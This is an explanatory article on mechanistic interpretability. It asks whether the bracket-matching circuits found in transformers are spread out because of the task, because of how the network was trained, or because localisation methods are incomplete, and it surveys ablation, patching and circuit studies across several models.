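# Why some transformer circuits are spread out: the structure of the task or unfinished localisation

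## Circuits, bracket matching and the question of spread

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the individual parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of the work is localisation, in which a researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and searches the network for the parts that carry it out. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, researchers find a few parts with large effects for some behaviours, and small effects across almost the whole network for others. Bracket matching, the task of closing `(` with `)` and `[` with `]` in the right order, is a recurring example of the second pattern. Researchers disagree about what this spread means. The network may really do the task that way, the search may be incomplete, or there may be no single set of parts to find.

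### Components and the residual stream

A transformer language model reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words, or single characters such as brackets). It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The model keeps one vector per token position, and each layer reads these vectors and adds the result of its computation to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It treats the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but carries information between layers.

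Attention heads and MLPs do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: it works out how much weight to give each earlier position, reads from those positions and writes the weighted mix at the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of ordinary neurons) works on each position separately. For one layer, then:

state after the layer = state before it + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP

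The final state is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of every head and every MLP. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 and used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so the sum has 144 head terms and 12 MLP terms. A component is usually one such term, though some researchers study smaller units, such as single neurons or pieces of a weight matrix. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that a researcher claims to carry out a given behaviour.

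The additive design makes localisation possible, because an experimenter can change one term of the sum and recompute everything after it. It also allows circuits to spread out, because every component reads the running total and can therefore use the output of any earlier component. The architecture does not confine a task to a small part of the model.

Space in the stream is also limited. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers already passed contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This crowding leads to superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, typically as a direction in its vector space. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than m features has to let their directions overlap. *Emergent phases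 of superposition* (2026) sets out this threshold for a small model with a bottleneck. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the resulting features as having fractional dimensionality, meaning that each has only part of a dimension to itself. One neuron may then take part in many unrelated features, and one feature may lie across many neurons. A neuron-by-neuron search can therefore find spread where a search over directions would not.

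### Removing and replacing components

Ablation tests whether a component matters by overwriting its output during a run and measuring how much worse the model performs. The result depends on the replacement value. Zero ablation, the simplest choice, uses zeros. But later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset, and removing that offset can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, which keeps the offset and removes only what varies between inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input, so later components get the kind of value they might normally receive.

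Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, the copying of internal values from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its internal activations. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's output with its stored output from the clean run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the patched run for every component maps these effects across the model. The map misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, such as one that registers "the answer is a city".

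Copying can also go the other way, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which is resample ablation, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it, and a component can pass one test and fail the other.

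The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". For patching, researchers rescale it:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The effect is then 3/6, or one half, so patching a single component restored half of the lost behaviour. Zhang and Nanda prefer this score to the probability of the right answer, partly because using probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

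### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the field's standard example of a localised result. It studies indirect object identification, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

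Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. They used path patching, which lets a patched value reach only chosen later components, to find the heads that act directly on the logits, then the heads that act on those heads, and so on towards the input. Three Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Four S-Inhibition Heads keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and Induction Heads, which take input from Previous Token Heads, detect the same repetition by another mechanism. Together these heads implement a simple procedure of listing the names, removing the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the right answer. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and uses 1.1% of all pairs of head and token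 position.

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for judging the circuit, which later work has kept using. All three rely on mean ablation, using averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit has to compute.

A circuit is faithful if it does on its own what the whole model does. The measure is |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the model and C is the circuit. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the model's average logit difference of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

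A circuit is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the model's performance on the task. A model might have two separate mechanisms that can each perform the task, in which case a circuit containing only one would be faithful but incomplete. The test for completeness is to remove the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall equally in both. The indirect-object circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

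The minimality criterion is that every part of the circuit is needed. A head meets it if there is some set of other heads such that removing the head after them changes the score. Every head passed, though some changed the score by only about 1% of its original value. A circuit that meets the criterion is not necessarily the smallest possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest one.

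The standard example of a compact circuit is therefore less tidy than its reputation suggests. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They counted eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads among the circuit's 26 heads. They also left the MLPs running throughout. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer's did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task. On that evidence, the set of heads is fairly compact, but the MLPs' contribution looks diffuse.

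Finding the heads also took a lot of manual work. Patching heads one at a time can miss much of a circuit. When Zhang and Nanda did this on the same model and scored the heads by logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Movers, whichever of two standard methods they used to corrupt the prompt.

### Bracket matching and the stack

The bracket task has an exact definition in formal language theory. Dyck(k, D) is the set of correctly nested strings with k types of bracket and nesting depth at most D. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The string `( [ ] ( ) )` belongs to Dyck(2, 2). The string `( [ ) ]` belongs to no Dyck language, because its pairs cross. The string `( [ ( ) ] )` nests correctly and reaches depth 3, so it belongs to Dyck(2, 3) but not Dyck(2, 2).

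A short algorithm solves the task with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. The algorithm pushes each opening bracket onto the stack. When it reaches a closing bracket, it pops the top entry and checks that the types agree. The top entry determines which closing bracket may come next. The algorithm runs as follows on the string `( [ ] (`.

| Token read | Operation | Stack afterwards (top at right) | Depth | Closer required |
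|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `[` | push | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| `]` | pop | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `(` | push | `( (` | 2 | `)` |

If D is 2, the string has reached its limit and `)` is the only legal next token. If D is larger, another opening bracket is also legal, and the stack determines only which closer would be correct. Only the third row needs the stack. A simpler rule, "close the opening bracket that appeared most recently", gives the right closer in the other three rows. In the third row, it would wrongly give a second `]` after the first, because the last opener in the text is `[`. A network that gets this position right must somehow ignore pairs that are already closed.

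A transformer has no stack, so it has to work out the quantities it needs to match brackets from the tokens it has read. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) list the depth, the type of bracket that would be on top of a stack, and the distance back to the most recent unmatched opener. Each has an exact value at every position, so an experimenter knows what to look for. In *Who cares about brackets?*, Clark, Roman and Thurnherr (2023) searched GPT-2 small for a bracket circuit and could not isolate one, even though the task looks at least as tractable as finding the indirect object.

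### Three sources of spread

Clark and colleagues considered that their result might reflect the limits of their methods or a highly distributed circuit. People usually put the question this way, but "the circuit is distributed" can mean two things. It may mean that any network needs many components to match brackets, or only that this network, after this training, uses many, while another could use few.

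Suppose that ablating components one at a time shows many small effects on bracket closing and no large ones. If a better search of the same network would find a few components that perform the task, the spread comes from the method. If it would not, but another equally accurate network could perform the task with few components, the spread comes from the trained network. If no equally accurate network could do so, the spread comes from the task.

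Testing a claim about the task requires constructing or training a network that matches brackets with few parts, or proving that no such network exists. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) constructed a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck(k, D). Its first layer computes the depth at each token, and its second uses the depth to find the most recent unclosed opener. This is strong evidence that bracket matching itself does not need many parts. It does not show that training would produce such weights, especially in a model that must also predict ordinary text.

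Testing claims about the trained network requires comparing networks that do the same task equally well but were trained differently, even if only the random seed differs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the indirect-object task in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose activations, copied from another prompt, would make the output follow that prompt. At a required success rate of 95%, models that differed only in their random seed needed either two or three heads. These counts are far below 26 because they include only enough heads to carry the answer, not every head that takes part. The small difference between seeds shows that the task alone does not fix the number.

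A network can also contain more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, extracted two subgraphs of GPT-2 that each identified the indirect object perfectly but shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. The network may therefore look diffuse even though each subgraph is sparse.

Testing a claim about the search method requires keeping the network fixed and changing how the search divides the model into units, what value it substitutes for a removed component, or how many components it removes at once. Running the same search on a network with a known, planted circuit also helps, because if the method misses that circuit, there is little reason to trust its finding that another circuit is spread out.

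## What has been found inside models that match brackets

Researchers have studied several different tasks under the name "bracket matching". In ordinary English, a model has to register that a parenthesis is open and work out whether the aside has finished. In a line of code, it has to count how many parentheses to close. It has to recover the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, as the stack algorithm does, only when there are several types of bracket. The networks studied range from two-layer transformers trained only on brackets to pretrained language models with seven billion parameters.

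### Blocking the route from the open bracket

In a hackathon project, Clark and colleagues studied bracket matching in English text in GPT-2 small. They looked for the circuit that detects whether the current position is inside parentheses. They could not measure this directly, so they used the probability of `)` as the next token as a proxy.

The first step was to look for heads that attend to the opening bracket more strongly before the closing bracket than after it. Counting from zero, head 5 in layer 2 and head 3 in layer 10 stood out, both on random strings and on 27 sentences written by GPT-4. But a head might attend to an open bracket for other reasons, such as tracking the length of a phrase, and further experiments gave no evidence that either head caused the behaviour.

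Next, Clark and colleagues blocked attention to the opening bracket. Setting an attention score to minus infinity makes the attention weight zero, so the later token can no longer read from the earlier one. Blocking the final token from attending to `(` in a single head made no difference to the probability of `)`, and blocking it in every head at once made little difference. The model stopped predicting `)` only when no token after `(` could attend to it. Clark and colleagues also tested the range between these extremes by blocking more layers and positions step by step, and the probability never changed suddenly.

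So by the time the model reaches the final token, other tokens already hold the information that a bracket is open. Clark and colleagues concluded that this information passes gradually through the intermediate positions and that many layers take part. The first claim is better supported than the second, because a single head that copied an "open bracket" signal forward at every position would also leave the signal in many places, and the final token would not need to attend to the bracket itself. The evidence against such a head is the smooth curve over layers, since blocking the head's layer should have produced a visible step.

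Clark and colleagues got a sharper result on a simplified version of the task, where `)` had to close the bracket after one token, as in `(a)`. They patched in activations from a string with `)` in place of `(`. Patching the attention outputs of the first three layers brought the probability of `)` almost to zero, and one pair of heads in those layers had a particularly strong effect. The pattern disappeared when they patched from a string with a random word in that place, and also when they switched to square brackets. The pair seems to have more to do with detecting a recent closing bracket than an open one, though without these controls it would have looked like a compact bracket circuit.

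Their last attempt returned to longer phrases such as "The main house (once grand and very elegant". They averaged the activations over many such prompts, with and without the bracket, and patched the averages into different layers. No layer or head stood out. A greedy search pointed to the later layers, but blocking the last few lowered the probability only gradually.

Clark and colleagues considered that their methods may be limited, that the circuit may be highly distributed, that the probability of `)` may be a poor proxy, or that the model may not have the concept they were looking for. They leaned towards a distributed circuit but did not treat the matter as settled, partly because they could not test every combination of heads. The right place to close a parenthesis in English also depends on the content of the sentence. Some components that affect the probability of `)` may therefore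 be responding to the end of a phrase, and part of the spread may come from this different computation.

### Many small contributions to the output

Code removes most of that ambiguity. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, ranging from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to models with 7 billion parameters, on prompts such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. Their tokenizers all have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so each model had to pick one of four tokens. All seven were perfect or nearly perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses. When it was four, the four GPT-2 models scored 0%, Llama2-7b 1%, Pythia-6.9b 83% and CodeLlama-7b 87%.

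Because the residual stream is a sum, every head and every MLP neuron adds separately to the logits of the four tokens. Rai and colleagues estimated each contribution with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a single component's output. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it raised the right token at least as much as any of the other three. They called a component's mechanism sound if it was correct on at least 70% of prompts in more than one of the four versions of the task.

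Few components met that standard. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 reached 70% on one version of the task, six on two versions, and one on all four. That one, head 0 in layer 30, was correct almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. Of the model's 131,072 neurons, 852 reached 70% on one version and six on two.

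Neurons are limited by their structure, because each one writes along a single fixed direction and can change only the size and sign of what it writes. One neuron in CodeLlama-7b raises `)` when its coefficient is negative and raises both `)))` and `))))` when it is positive. When the answer is four parentheses, it can therefore raise the right token, but it also raises the token for three. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion. They found no component with high precision, meaning one that promotes a token only when that token is the right answer.

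At the last step before the output, bracket closing in these models is diffuse, in that the prediction is the sum of many contributions, most of them unselective. But the models can get the answer right without all of these contributions. Rai and colleagues ranked components by how many versions of the task they handled and how well they promoted the right token, then multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads raised its accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every version, except for GPT-2 small on four parentheses. Amplifying 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL had no effect on the three-parenthesis version.

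The steering result shows that a few heads carry enough information to determine the answer, but not how many components it takes to produce that information. These heads use the output of earlier components, and Rai and colleagues deliberately examined only the last step. A head can also matter to the computation without being a good one to amplify. When they amplified the ten top-ranked heads in GPT-2 medium, accuracy was about 100%, but it fell to 4% when they also amplified five heads that activation patching had picked out at earlier positions.

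In Pythia-6.9b, the steering method and activation patching identified different sets of heads. After excluding the one head that both methods identified, Rai and colleagues found that amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads gave about 100% accuracy. So more than one group of heads in this model can determine the answer. All these results come from synthetic prompts built on one template. They also assume that contributions to the logits add up, which could hide components that suppress noise.

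### Decodable variables and used variables

A network trained only on brackets doesn't use its components for any other task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck(20, 10). The networks chose the correct closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

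To find out which bracket variables such a network uses, researchers fitted probes, which are simple models that try to recover a variable from the network's internal states. The probes recovered nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 and the distance between brackets in the nesting tree with a correlation of 0.35. The top of the stack was visible in the attention pattern. At a closing bracket, the second-layer head put at least 98% of its attention on the matching opener.

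Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Removing the two directions that best encoded distance did not reduce it either, although removing two random directions reduced it by about 20 percentage points. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention to the matching opener on harder versions of the task, accuracy fell by about 97 points, compared with about one point when they blocked attention to a random position.

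Probing alone would therefore have revealed bracket information in more places than the removal tests could show the network depends on. Probes can also detect structure that did not come from training. Ji and colleagues decoded nesting depth from Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, before it was trained, with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect).

The attention step in the small networks does still seem to use the probes' directions for depth and distance. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one to determine where it attends. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the matching opener fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. Timing may explain why the two tests gave different results. The probes came from states in the final block, and a change made after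 the attention step cannot alter where the head attended.

These networks are evidence that ordinary training can produce a compact solution, which the two-layer construction by Yao and colleagues could not show. However, with only two heads and two MLPs, there was little room for any other kind of solution. Sharma and colleagues also point out that their tasks depend on retrieving a single earlier token, which may favour sparse attention over distributed computation. The solution was not unique even in this small architecture, since one further training run reached comparable accuracy with the first layer's head specialised instead of the second's.

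Some other specially trained models also contain compact bracket mechanisms, such as the nesting-depth counter in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). *SMolLM* (2026) reports both compact and spread-out bracket mechanisms in one family of models, which generate molecules as text in a notation where brackets must balance. The models run the same block of four attention heads eight times. In the version with 206,000 parameters, ablating one head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left other kinds of error unchanged. In the version with 53,000 parameters, ablating any single head raised bracket errors by at most 3 points in one training run. Over three runs the average increase was 10 points, and the head responsible was not always the same.

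The smaller model was therefore more diffuse. Rai and colleagues similarly found that larger language models generally needed fewer amplified heads. Neither study varied size alone over enough models to establish a trend, but the molecule models show that two networks can learn the same notation and divide the computation differently.

### Five stages in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues give the most detailed account of a bracket mechanism in a pretrained language model. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for 144 components in total. Its developers released 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Ji and colleagues gave the model strings from Dyck(2, 10) and Dyck(4, 16) and scored it wherever the next token was a closing bracket.

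The model is not very good at this task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction at the end of training was the correct closer 59.5% of the time, an opening bracket 31.0% of the time, and the wrong closer only 6.0% of the time. An opening bracket is legal at 89% of the scored positions. Among the four closers alone, the model ranked the right one first 86.0% of the time. Most of its errors are therefore about whether to close a bracket rather than which closer to use. To isolate the choice of closer, Ji and colleagues also measured the logit difference between the correct closer and a randomly chosen wrong one, which they call the contrast.

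To find candidate components, the researchers zero-ablated each of the 144 components separately. They also ran a greedy search that restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of the original contrast. They then assigned roles using attention patterns, probes, path patching and direct contributions to the logits. The resulting circuit has 26 components and roughly follows the stack algorithm.

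| Stage | Layers | Heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Update the stack | 1–5 | 3 | 5 |
| Read the required bracket type | 7, 9, 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Turn the type into a closer | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape the final prediction | 13–15 | 0 | 3 |

The bracket circuit and the indirect-object circuit each have 26 components, though the totals are not quite comparable because the first includes ten MLPs and the second counts only attention heads. Still, the count alone gives little reason to call one circuit compact and the other diffuse.

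To test the roles, Ji and colleagues asked what information the components pass on. They fitted a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the residual stream, for each of four variables: the current token (11 dimensions), the contents of the stack (24), the position in the string (32) and the required closer (3). The stack subspace has 24 dimensions because it covers six places in the stack with four possible bracket types each. If o is a component's output and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a subspace, the output splits into two parts:

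part inside the subspace = U Uᵀ o

part outside the subspace = o − U Uᵀ o

Removing a variable means passing on only the part of a component's output that lies outside the variable's subspace. When Ji and colleagues removed the stack subspace from the eight components that update the stack, closer accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing the required-closer subspace from 15 later components lowered accuracy to 39.3%, and random subspaces again made almost no difference. Although they fitted the subspaces on synthetic strings, removing the stack subspace also cut accuracy on 177 closing brackets in natural text, from 83.6% to 58.2%.

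The stack information needs only 24 directions, but it is not neatly divided among components. Removing the stack subspace from the layer 3 MLP alone lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, and removing it from the layer 1 MLP alone lowered it by 2.5 points. The same removal in layer 2 slightly improved accuracy. Removing the stack directions from all eight components together lowered accuracy by 46.6 points, far more than any of these single removals. The size of a bracket mechanism therefore depends on the unit being counted. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into small pieces, and its graph for closing one angle bracket has 158 of them.

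The reverse test keeps the named variables and discards the rest. Ji and colleagues reduced the outputs of 24 components to the four named subspaces and replaced the outputs of the eight heads in layer 0 with their average at each position. The model kept 76.3% of its contrast. When they also kept the 64 directions along which the rest of each component's output varied most, the model kept 91.9%. About 16% of the contrast therefore depends on these extra directions, and no one has yet assigned them a meaning.

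All the other components ran normally during the test that gave 76.3%, so the result does not show that the circuit could do the task alone. Directions chosen only for how much the outputs vary, none of which was a named variable, kept 90.3% of the contrast. The removal tests, which included random controls, are better evidence that the stack variables matter.

Which components count as part of the circuit also depends on the experiment. The list of 26 includes five heads that read the required type, while the subspace tests use eleven reading heads, four from that list and seven others. These heads are less decisive than the single retrieval head in the small bracket-only networks. Head 1 in layer 14, a late reader, gave the matching opener about 18% of its attention on average. When Ji and colleagues substituted a key from an opener of a different type, this fell to about 6%, so the head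 responds to bracket type. The three MLPs in the last stage work against the correct closer on average. Removing the required-closer directions from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

### The same model at different stages of training

Across the released checkpoints, with two types of bracket, the greedy search needed 24 components to recover 80% of the contrast at training step 1,000, 22 at step 4,000, 16 at step 16,000, 17 at step 32,000 and 13 at the final step, 143,000. By this measure the circuit became more compact, though not steadily. A greedy search can miss smaller sets, so these numbers are upper limits on the size of the smallest sufficient set. The 80% is also a share of each checkpoint's own contrast, so the amount to recover changes during training.

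Individual heads changed roles as well. At step 1,000, ablating head 4 in layer 7 lowered the contrast by 0.28. By step 32,000, ablating the same head raised it by 0.24. Ablating head 2 in that layer made almost no difference at step 1,000 but lowered the contrast by 0.22 at the end of training.

The eight heads in layer 0 reorganised more. Ji and colleagues zero-ablated them together and one at a time at several checkpoints, with four types of bracket. A negative number means the contrast rose.

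| Training step | Fall in contrast, all eight heads together | Sum of the eight separate falls |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing all eight heads together eliminated most of the intact model's contrast of 3.55, but the effects of removing each head separately added up to almost nothing. Positive and negative effects partly cancel in that sum, but even their absolute values total only 0.46. A search that removed one head at a time would have missed the whole group. By the end of training, the separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect, while the intact model's contrast was almost unchanged at 3.54. Training had redistributed the computation without making the model better or worse at telling the closing brackets apart.

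The measured contribution of the eight heads depends on the ablation method. At the end of training, on another batch of synthetic strings, setting their outputs to zero (zero ablation) lowered the contrast by 1.78, while replacing the outputs with their average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of the loss under zero ablation is therefore an offset that varies with position but is the same for every string, and little of it is information about the particular brackets. In natural text the two figures were much closer, 2.28 and 1.69, which shows that the heads pass on information specific to the input there. The figures at step 32,000 come from zero ablation, so what the heads supplied redundantly at that stage may have been largely the offset.

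All of this comes from one model, Pythia-1B, and Ji and colleagues identified the circuit on synthetic strings rather than natural text. Pythia-1B has only partly learned to match brackets, with an accuracy of about 60%. A model that closes brackets reliably might have a more settled mechanism.

### What each reading can claim

The stack subspace in Pythia-1B is the best evidence so far that the computation itself is spread out. The experimenters knew what information they were looking for, checked it against random controls and still found it divided among several components. The low selectivity that Rai and colleagues measured also supports this view. But both findings concern particular trained networks, and the two-layer networks of Sharma and colleagues are evidence against the stronger claim that any network needs many components to match brackets.

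Progress since the hackathon gives some support to the view that localisation is unfinished. Clark and colleagues found no circuit in GPT-2 small, but Ji and colleagues later described a circuit with 26 components and testable roles. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. The layer 0 heads are better evidence, because the network stayed the same and the effect appeared or vanished depending on the method of removal. The unnamed directions that raised the retained contrast from 76.3% to 91.9% also show that the description is incomplete.

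The two disjoint sets of attention heads in Pythia-6.9b support the view that there is no single circuit to find. Both are in the same network, and either can determine the answer, although Rai and colleagues had to amplify them to show this. The changes between training runs and between checkpoints are weaker evidence because they show only that different networks can match brackets in different ways. Each network could still have exactly one circuit.

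## The view that the spread belongs to the computation

A circuit spread across many components may correctly describe how a network works. The strong form of this view is that the task requires many components in any network. The weaker form is that training tends to divide the work among many components even when a few would be enough. The mathematics of Dyck languages is relevant to the strong form but not to the weaker one, which is a claim about training.

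### How many parts bracket matching needs

Some behaviours involve many steps or variables, and some part of the network must compute each one. On this view, the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B has five stages because its task takes many steps.

Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) seems to support the strong view. Hahn proved that a transformer cannot handle two types of bracket in arbitrarily long and deep strings unless its number of layers or heads grows with the length of the string. In ordinary attention the scores are bounded, so the weight on any one of n tokens is at most a constant divided by n, and the effect of changing one bracket elsewhere in the string on the final output shrinks at the same rate. Yet one bracket can determine whether a string nests correctly. On long enough strings, the model therefore cannot give confidently different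 answers to two strings that differ in one place. Hahn reached a similar conclusion for hard attention, in which a head reads only the position with the highest score.

But interpretability researchers usually test much easier versions of the task. Ji and colleagues, for example, limited the depth to 10 or 16. Yao and colleagues gave two constructions for such bounded languages. The first uses hard attention and D + 1 layers to recognise strings in Dyck(k, D), matching brackets from the innermost pairs outwards. The second, described earlier, uses ordinary attention and generates correct strings with two layers, whatever the value of D.

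Both constructions need memory of order log k per token in each layer, which is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one of k bracket types. A recurrent network needs memory of order D log k because it has to carry the whole stack from one token to the next. With four types and a maximum depth of 16, the transformer needs about 2 bits per token in each layer and the recurrent network needs about 32 bits, ignoring constant factors. The transformer needs less because it can attend to the opening bracket, which is still in the text, and copy its type instead of storing the stack.

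Pythia-1B does store something like a stack, but those variables are part of the method it learned. A network that used the two-layer method would not need them, so the number of variables in a circuit is a poor guide to the number the task requires. Sharma and colleagues also obtained accurate two-layer networks by ordinary training, so the strong view fails for synthetic brackets.

This view may still hold for other tasks. Closing a parenthesis in English requires some judgement about whether the aside has ended, and no one has a two-layer construction for that. Even for such a task, the number of steps it requires would explain how many different roles a circuit has, but not why dozens of components share one role.

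### How training can divide a signal

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a precise account of how training can produce this kind of sharing. It studies networks of H parallel pathways, each a chain of L matrices, whose outputs add up. The sum resembles the residual stream, although these pathways contain no attention or nonlinear steps. Suppose the network has to produce a signal of strength s, and the pathways contribute s₁, s₂, …, s_H. Any split that adds up to s fits the data equally well, so whether one pathway produces the whole signal or many share it depends on how the network trains.

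The splits differ in sharpness, which measures how steeply the error rises around a solution. When the layers within each pathway are balanced, Kim and Lee show that a solution's sharpness for this signal is:

sharpness = L × (s₁^(2 − 2/L) + s₂^(2 − 2/L) + … + s_H^(2 − 2/L))

For L greater than 2, the exponent is greater than 1, so several small terms add up to less than one large term. For example, with four pathways of four layers each and a total signal of strength 1, the sharpness is 4 if one pathway carries the whole signal and 2 if each carries a quarter.

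Gradient descent, the standard method of training by repeated small corrections, can settle only where the sharpness is below 2 divided by the step size. With a step size of 0.4, the limit is 5 and the single-pathway solution is stable. Raising the step size to 0.8 lowers the limit to 2.5, which makes that solution unstable but leaves the balanced one stable.

Early in training, a pathway with a slight head start grows faster than the others and comes to carry most of the signal. As it does so, the sharpness passes the limit and the corrections begin to overshoot. The error then alternates between too high and too low, and during these oscillations the signal moves from the dominant pathway to the others. This shift stops once the sharpness is back at the limit, so the pathways may end up only partly balanced. Kim and Lee saw the same transition in a small nonlinear network with two pathways.

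This is the best theoretical support for treating spread as a fact about a network. In the balanced example, a researcher who removed one pathway at a time would correctly find that each of the four contributes a quarter of the output, with none acting as a backup for another.

The result also limits the argument because it depends on the step size. With small steps, one pathway keeps the whole signal, so gradient descent has no general tendency to spread work out. The proof also assumes weights that start aligned with the target, whereas language models train on small batches of varied text, usually with more elaborate optimisers and a changing step size. It does not show that the same pressure acts on attention heads. In Pythia-1B, the bracket circuit became more compact during training, which a steady drift towards balance would not produce.

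Experiments on spare capacity also give mixed results. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes three 12-layer transformers, with one head per layer, trained on a retrieval task that three heads can solve. Each network used four heads, so training did not reach the minimum. But most of the other heads did no useful work, so spare capacity alone was not enough to make these circuits diffuse.

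*INCRT* (2026) makes the bolder claim that the architecture necessarily produces redundancy among attention heads. As evidence of this redundancy, it cites a translation model that lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, when earlier researchers removed 38 of its 48 heads. A few useful heads among many idle ones would explain that result at least as well as work shared by all 48.

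There is also some evidence about parallel pathways in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated circuit search on a copying task in five Pythia models. In the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of the connections recurred in all three searches on fresh data of the same kind, but the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test data. A model with several real pathways would produce this pattern, but so would an unstable search or a model in which many different subsets of connections happen to be sufficient. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the last two explanations directly supported by their data and the first only consistent with it. To test whether the pathways are real, they would have to ablate several of the circuits and see what the model could still do.

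### Many rules in place of one algorithm

The pathways in Kim and Lee's networks all carry the same signal, but work can also spread across components that each do something different. The best-known example is the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues proposed in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024).

Nikankin and colleagues traced the answers to simple arithmetic prompts to a sparse set of MLP neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the input, such as an operand within a certain range, and promotes the answers that fit the pattern. One neuron's pattern usually fits many answers, but the right answer gets support from many neurons at once. They found that this combination explained most of the models' accuracy and was already its main source early in training. Rai and colleagues measured similar contributions to bracket closing, which were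 independent and unselective.

If this account is right, looking for the one component that adds is a mistake, because the model never runs an addition algorithm as a unit. Later findings are harder to reconcile with this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a procedure that resembles rotating the hands of a clock. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-ten addition to reason about cyclic concepts, which suggests a procedure with uses beyond written sums.

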